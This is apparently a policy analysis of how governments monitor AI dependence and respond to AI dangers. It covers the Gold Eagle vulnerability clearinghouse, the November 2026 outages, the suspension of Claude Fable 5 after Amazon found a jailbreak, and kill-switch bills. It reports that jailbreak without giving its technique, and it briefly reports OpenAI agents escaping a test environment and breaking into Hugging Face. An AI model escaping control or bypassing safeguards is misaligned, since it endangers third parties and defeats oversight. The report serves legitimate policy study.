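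The wording of the question greatly affects the measured rate of AI adoption. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about "any business function". A Federal Reserve note (2026) marks the change on its adoption chart because the new wording may account for part of any rise across that date.

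Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count businesses or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. If nine shops employ 10 people each, a factory employs 110, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the businesses use AI, but 55% of the workers are employed by a business that does. The gap between small and large firms persisted in data up to August 9. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest.

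Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that reported using AI to the Census Bureau with a survey in which about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work. Many of these people work for large companies, but some may be using a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. Their manager would then tell the Census Bureau in good faith that the business doesn't use AI. A security official would particularly want to know about these cases, because nobody at the company will have checked what data the chatbot can access.

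International comparisons are harder. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 42% of Danish businesses used AI in 2025, compared with an EU average of 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with American ones, because Eurostat counts only businesses with at least ten employees and asks about a list of specific technologies, while the American survey includes the smallest employers and lets them decide what counts as AI.

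Businesses have become good at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed reports that businesses surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by a quarter within six months, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and 21% were. Officials can therefore use the survey to estimate how widely businesses will use AI about six months ahead, but not what they will use it for.

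These surveys have serious gaps as a guide to infrastructure security. A power company that uses AI to write its newsletter gives the same answer as one that uses AI to balance the grid. The Census Bureau puts its questions about AI only to businesses, so it misses the many American water systems that cities run. And when a company answers yes, officials still don't know which model it uses or who hosts it.

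### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated a draft law that would improve the figures. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, devote sections 244 to 248 to data on AI adoption and its effects on work:

- Section 244 would have the Census Bureau test a new series of statistics on how workers move between occupations that AI affects.
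- Section 245 would fund prizes for better ways to measure which tasks AI can automate.
- Section 246 would invite AI developers, cloud companies and other businesses to share anonymised data on the use of AI at work. The Labor Department would publish totals at least every six months, unless it judged that publication would do more harm than good.
- Section 247 would add or improve questions on AI in five federal surveys, including the type of AI and how often people use it.
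- Section 248 would develop common standards for the data.

These sections are about jobs, not security. The data in section 246 would come closest to what Stein and colleagues proposed, but officials could use it only for statistics, not enforcement. That limit should make companies more willing to take part. It would also mean that an official who saw in the raw data that a water company depended heavily on a faulty model could not use the data to enforce safety rules against it. The published totals could still help if the Labor Department broke them down by industry and host. The draft provides $7 million for the programme through 2030 and no new money for the survey questions.

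### From report to patch: the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Officials know more about dependence on ordinary software than about dependence on AI. Information about software dependence has become more urgent because AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created, is meant to help. The White House launched it on July 14, 2026.

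According to the law firm Steptoe, the clearinghouse under the order consists of the treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the directors of the NSA and CISA. AI developers, open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The White House did not name the first participants, though SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

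Imagine that a security team uses an AI model to scan a free software library and finds a flaw that would let an intruder take over any computer running it. An electricity company uses a billing program that contains the library. The flaw would go through these steps:

1. The team reports the flaw. Gold Eagle takes in the report, checks whether the flaw is real, and removes duplicates, since several teams with the same AI model may find the same flaw.
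2. The report goes to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA sponsors. Software, including AI, helps to rank the reports by urgency.
3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports for decades, decide whether to coordinate the response. If they do, they contact the people who maintain the library.
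4. The maintainers write a patch. The maker of the billing program then has to add the repaired library to its own product.
5. The electricity company tests the new version and installs it.

Gold Eagle has the most influence over the first three steps. Software companies write the patches, and infrastructure operators install them (Mayer Brown, 2026). The clearinghouse can tell these companies and operators which flaws are most urgent, but it cannot order them to act.

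Not every report has to go through Gold Eagle. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* directs people to report flaws through VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports. Many researchers report flaws directly to the software's maker.

### How Gold Eagle narrowed

In July, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together through a clearinghouse to rank and fix cyber vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse was already taking in and checking reports, and its managers were building a way to share them without leaks.

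A CISA fact sheet of August 14 described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) concludes that the government had substantially reduced the programme to a sorting layer for VINCE. ExecutiveGov reports more mildly that CISA regards Gold Eagle as an additional channel for reports while its older disclosure programme continues. The legal briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) still lists faster patching among Gold Eagle's functions. The fact sheet may therefore describe only the part that existed in August, but it contained no firm commitment to the rest.

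The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, or how quickly. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped. The government could track whether patching was getting faster by recording only the day each flaw was reported and the day half of the affected operators had installed the patch.

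Moussouris also doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts, and warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Corridor, thought the programme unnecessary. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this job, instead of putting the Treasury in charge. The Treasury knows the banks, some of which were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos, but it has little experience with the programmers who maintain free software.

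Gold Eagle's store of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November on an incident at FinCEN, the financial crime bureau of the Treasury, which hosts Gold Eagle. Nothing suggests that the incident affected Gold Eagle, but it is a reason to keep details of an unrepaired flaw in as few places as possible.

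In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, says companies may also hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because it is unclear what legal protection they would receive. The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Section 301 of the draft Great American AI Act would renew it.

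### Is patching the real bottleneck?

Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts were asking from the first day whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find more. Finding more flaws can lengthen the backlog of patches waiting to be installed. If a hospital's technicians can install 40 patches a month and 60 arrive, 120 will be waiting after six months. If AI doubles the number of flaws found and software makers repair them all, 120 patches will arrive each month and 480 will be waiting after six months, four times as many.

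Attackers exploit flaws while the backlog remains. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant found that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had begun to exploit the flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI can now produce an exploit for a new flaw within minutes. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them.

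The flood of reports also makes it harder to choose what to fix first. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* describes how AI tools are overwhelming CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws that American banks rely on for defence and legal compliance. The quality of the catalogue's entries has fallen sharply.

Discovery still matters, since nobody can repair a flaw that nobody has found, and a criminal with an open-weight model may find it first. A hospital also doesn't need to install every patch at once. If only 5% of the 120 monthly patches repair flaws that would let an attacker reach something important, technicians could easily install those six, provided they knew which ones they were. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August for this reason. Gold Eagle could be valuable even in its reduced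 form if it uses the government's knowledge of what foreign hackers are looking for to identify those six. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, expects small operators such as towns to benefit most, because they can't afford to do this analysis themselves.

The federal government can set deadlines for fixing security flaws in its own computers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reports that agencies had until October 29 to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI helped find the flaws, which could let hackers take over a web server without a password.

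### How financial authorities watch for dependence on AI

Banks have long had to report their weaknesses to supervisors, so financial authorities have a head start. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, identified four AI-related weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, traders' models that react alike, cyberattacks, and errors in models or their data.

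In October 2025 the FSB followed this with a report on how authorities could monitor those weaknesses. Its indicators for dependence on suppliers cover how critical the services that rely on AI are, how concentrated the suppliers are, and how hard it would be for a bank to replace one. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings would score low on criticality, even if every other bank used the same chatbot. A bank that could not detect fraud without one company's model would score high on all three if its competitors also used that model. The FSB concluded that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. They lacked data, and their differing definitions of AI made it hard to combine figures from different countries.

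The Bank of England has some of the figures that the FSB wants. In 2024 it and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in Britain and found that:

- 75% were already using AI.
- A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022.
- The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud companies that firms named, 44% of the model suppliers and 33% of the data suppliers.
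- 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

The concentration figures count named suppliers, so one that runs a bank's spam filter counts as much as one that runs its payments. The figures are also minimum estimates, because a bank's direct supplier may itself depend on one of the three largest cloud companies. Firms in the survey rated only about one in six of their uses of AI as highly important. By that measure, the failure of one AI supplier in 2024 would have caused considerable inconvenience but probably not a financial crisis.

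The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, said in April 2025 that it was concerned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI trading systems could all sell at once in a crisis. It planned to keep monitoring these risks through surveys, supervisors' conversations with banks, and discussions with AI experts. In December 2025 the Bank added that lenders could lose money if AI companies' share prices fell, even if the lenders used no AI themselves, because AI companies were borrowing more to build data centres.

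Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers on August 28, 2026. Faegre Drinker reports that he called cyber risk the most immediate danger from frontier AI and warned that an attack could spread between countries through the suppliers that banks share. He also said many countries have no procedures for the release of advanced models.

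In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for what it called a wait-and-see approach and asked for stress tests built around AI. In one, supervisors might tell every large bank that its main AI supplier had been unavailable since the morning, and ask which services had stopped by the evening. The answers would reveal dependence that a survey might miss, including dependence that the banks had not noticed. Since January 2025 British regulators have had the power to supervise technology companies that the Treasury designates as critical to finance, but a year later the Treasury had designated none.

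The EU gets its information from contracts. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and submit it to supervisors. The European authorities combined the registers to see which suppliers mattered most, and in November 2025 designated 19 as critical. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models banks can use through those cloud companies.

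A register seems the best method so far for tracking dependence because it lists the supplier, whereas the Census Bureau's question only shows whether a business uses AI. It would also work for hospitals and electricity companies, though many of them have less experience with such paperwork than banks do. It misses AI that employees use without a contract, and it may not show which model a cloud service uses.

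### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

In one week, faults stopped services at some of the largest organisations in the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported the causes in the table, which come mainly from the organisations themselves.

| Date | What stopped | Stated cause | Stated link to AI |
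|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including email | Hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer | Microsoft denied one |
| November 13 | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | Fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network | None |
| November 16 | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | None |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | Internal update | None |
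| November 17 | An internal NSA network for classified messages | Maintenance; patches for the PHP flaws | AI had helped to find the flaws |

Many people suspected an attack. The FBI's cyber specialists had joined the investigations "from day one", according to *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026), and on November 18 the FBI's deputy director told a House committee that they had found no sign of malicious activity. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the same, and the White House repeated it publicly that day in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026). The officials blamed ageing equipment, more frequent patches and upgrades, and the new abilities of AI.

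Their evidence dealt mainly with whether somebody had attacked the systems. But AI can contribute to an outage without an attacker. An AI agent might change a setting by mistake, or a programmer might use AI to write a faulty update. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", which seems to rule out the first possibility but less clearly rules out the second. The other companies did not give enough detail to show whether either had happened.

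AI can also contribute to an outage indirectly, by finding so many flaws that technicians have to rush to install patches. This is the only link that an official confirmed. Clayton told Fox News that after organisations patched the PHP flaws, some systems did not "come back up", including at the NSA. The agency had mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, but anyone who classified the outage from the agency's statement alone would have recorded no connection with AI.

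Extending Clayton's explanation to the whole week would be a mistake. Microsoft had started installing its faulty fix in the summer, months before the PHP alert. Large computer systems also often fail for ordinary reasons. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes 43% of periods of downtime to problems with networks and other computer equipment. Five well-known cases in a week are too few to show whether patches for AI-discovered flaws are causing more outages. To find out, officials would have to compare organisations that had just installed such patches with similar ones that had not.

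Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told the House committee that the government would ask companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. With a list of patch dates, an investigator could see within minutes whether an update had begun just before a system failed. The list would be more useful if it also recorded whether AI had found the flaw or written the repair. Officials would have to guard the list, because an attacker who learned which flaw a company was about to repair could try to exploit it first.

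## What can a government do when monitoring shows a danger?

Officials can usually leave a company to repair an outage caused by a faulty update, but when they are warned that a popular AI model could help attackers, they have to decide how far to interfere with it. The US government faced this decision after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one, and the company switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

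### What officials knew

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 soon after its release. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

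Some officials were already uneasy. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

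The government may also have had secret intelligence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

It is unclear whether the government tested Amazon's claim before acting on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). An official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that someone had to address the problem. Neither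 official gave dates or results.

### What Anthropic was told

Anthropic notified the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. The source said officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Administration officials say they had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

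A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to work out which report had probably led to the order.

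The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that he refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official who accused the company of not taking the problem seriously, and a source close to Anthropic who said it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model but was willing to repair its safeguards.

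### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's message was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national in the world. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

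Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreigners who worked at Anthropic, possibly including engineers who could have repaired the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the order led to a shutdown for Americans too.

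Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law authorizes the order. Users receive answers from Fable 5 but not its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well.

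The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rule on foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

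In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the government's side more seriously. If a model's answer helps somebody build a cyberweapon, the answer itself may count as controlled technology, which would justify controls on dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

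Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had no authority for the order. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had that authority.

### Users, allies and the return of access

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so most customers had a substitute, but the shutdown was still disruptive. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for internal tools that called the suspended models automatically, and to check a replacement against their own rules and contracts before switching. Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks, which was the opposite of what the government wanted.

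In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, since the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, and Americans lost access too. But a British hospital that used Fable 5 would have had to find another model whatever Washington's motive.

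Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington within two days. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company hoped to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. The government then restored access in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again on July 1.

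The main repair was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before.

### Justified, disproportionate or political?

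The case for the order rests on what the jailbreak allowed. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. If so, anybody with a Fable 5 account could have used abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and each extra day online would have given attackers more time. An official responded to the complaint that the government had singled out one company by telling Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos.

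Anthropic tested the technique on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. This evidence is detailed, but Anthropic ran the tests on its own product, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic.

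Some critics suspected a political motive behind the Commerce Department's June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Faegre Drinker, a federal judge ruled on August 27 that the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. That ruling concerned a different department's decision, so it doesn't prove that the Commerce Department was retaliating too. The Commerce Department also lifted its order within three weeks, after technical changes, which fits a security motive better than a wish to punish.

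On the public evidence, officials were right to treat the warning as urgent, but they used a much stronger measure than they justified. A new classifier solved the problem to the government's satisfaction. Officials could have demanded one on June 12, with a short deadline, and limited the model's hacking functions in the meantime. This judgement would change if CAISI had confirmed before the order that the jailbreak unlocked abilities no other public model had, but the government has not published such a finding.

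### Acting on evidence that officials cannot share

Governments sometimes have good reasons to hide the evidence for a warning. If an informant had reported that a Chinese group was using the jailbreak, a detailed letter to Anthropic might have exposed the informant. But officials can often describe a flaw without saying how they learned of it. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the government had little to gain by withholding the technical details.

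Secrecy can also make the danger last longer. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days to study attacks on the safeguards. If officials had shared their suspicion about the Chinese group, the company could have searched those records for the technique, found the accounts and closed them.

Outsiders need a way to check a secret claim. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency that could open a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. Independent evaluators would have to confirm the danger, and the agency would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Three days is very short for testing a frontier model from scratch, but the agency would only have to check one claim against pre-release results it already had.

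Such a procedure would also help the government, because a company that expects a fair review has less to fear from reporting a jailbreak. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with officials about their models.

### From a warning to an emergency order

The table lists a government's main options, from the mildest to the most severe.

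| Response | Example from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | CISA's alerts about software flaws | Attackers can read it, and private companies can ignore it |
| Private request | Officials ask Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos | No public record and no appeal |
| Patch | Anthropic adds a classifier to Fable 5 | Blocks some harmless work |
| Restricted access | Mythos 5 returns to more than 100 American organisations | Leaves out many defenders, especially abroad |
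| Recall | Fable 5 goes offline worldwide | Stops all legitimate use |
| Emergency order under a law written for AI | None in the United States | A government could use it against companies it dislikes |

A private request can work within hours. Anthropic quickly complied with the request about the telecommunications company, according to a source close to it. OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 also began with a private request. But these requests are not fully voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

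Officials could respond more consistently if they had an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on four measures: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. Because the companies that wrote the scale would also be the ones facing a recall, officials would have to do their own scoring.

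Rasser similarly matches the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records. Temporary restrictions would follow if users could get around the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

The company also has to be able to carry out a restriction. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, but it could have separated verified businesses from anonymous accounts, or programming questions from requests for recipes. If the government had restricted access in one of those ways, most people could have kept using Fable 5.

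### Why none of this retrieves an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a private request from the government can stop only further downloads from the official page. A patch helps only those who choose to install it, and criminals will keep the old version. If 10,000 people had copies and 99% of them deleted theirs after a government recall, 100 people would still have the model, and any one of them could put it back online.

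Export controls are no better. According to the Harvard Law Review, the American rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. The US government also cannot require a license for what a Chinese company publishes in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, though they think it can regulate AI better at home.

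The June order shows that a recall can delay a danger only briefly. Less than five months later, anybody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. A government can still respond to a model like that by publishing warnings, asking cloud companies not to host it, helping likely targets repair their systems, and investigating people who use it to commit crimes. These measures reduce the damage but don't bring the model back under anyone's control.

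### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want to replace improvised orders with a proper emergency power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But one draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so work on the bill began before the disclosure.

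The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, or shut down the whole system. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an older version.

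In an emergency, the process would run as follows:

1. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may include a shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and records, warns users as far as it can, and confirms that it has obeyed. CISA verifies this, and the secretary reports to Congress.
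4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that ignored an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

The power would not have applied in June, so this would have helped only by giving everyone a clearer procedure to argue about. The secretary could act only after a covered incident had occurred, meaning that a model had resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitoring, escaped control, or done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that might help a hacker does not meet that definition.

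The bill might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Its definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test of its models' hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

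Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that he wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again. In the Senate, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead make the NSA's review of new models mandatory, with penalties, so that officials could find a danger before a recall became necessary, according to Faegre Drinker.

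### Emergency powers in Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2025 that ministers lacked powers they would need in an AI emergency, such as powers to make companies share information or to restrict public access to a model. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly fill this gap by letting ministers direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. A minister told MPs that a direction would have to be "necessary and proportionate" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*). The government would have to consider the direction's economic effects and whether a milder measure would work.

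Some MPs wanted to go further. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

A switch of this kind works only on equipment within the government's reach. If a dangerous model ran in Virginia, closing a data centre in Manchester would not stop it. A shutdown could also do harm, since the same data centre might store a hospital's patient records. Britain would therefore need a list of what each data centre supports before it could use the switch safely. It would also need an agreement with the United States about models hosted there.

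### Preparing before the emergency

Legal powers help little unless officials are ready to use them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the US government's readiness for three scenarios: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It looks for gaps in the government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to each threat. The paper draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come.

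Milder versions of two of these scenarios happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, and Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, though for hacking rather than biology. In the second case, the government had plenty of staff for meetings but depended heavily on Anthropic for expertise. Axios reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, could take government specialists line by line through how the company's models behave under stress. His help was useful, but his company badly wanted the product he was explaining back on the market.

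A government could reduce this dependence through surge hiring, which means quickly bringing in outside experts for the length of a crisis. It has to arrange this in advance, because a US federal agency takes about 100 days on average to hire somebody and a security clearance can take months more. The Fable 5 dispute lasted less than three weeks. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30. He suggests that his proposed agency should be able to borrow specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories and pay more than normal government salaries. Officials could also give security clearances to a reserve of academics and former laboratory employees before they are needed. They would have to check each person's shareholdings, because many people who understand frontier models own part of a company that makes them and might gain if a rival's model were recalled.

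Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, are an inexpensive way to find mistakes in a plan. Suppose that in May 2026 the Commerce Department had invited a few AI companies to discuss an imaginary order against foreign users. Somebody would probably have asked how a company could tell which users were foreign, and the department would have learned that afternoon that such an order would shut off a model for everyone. Lutnick told Amodei that shutting it off for everyone was the aim, but the exercise could at least have given other departments and allied governments a chance to prepare.

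### False alarms and missed warnings

A government that acts on every warning will shut down many harmless models, but one that waits for proof will sometimes act too late. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose officials receive 100 warnings, five of which concern a real danger. Each shutdown costs the economy $1 billion, and each dangerous model that stays online causes $20 billion in damage.

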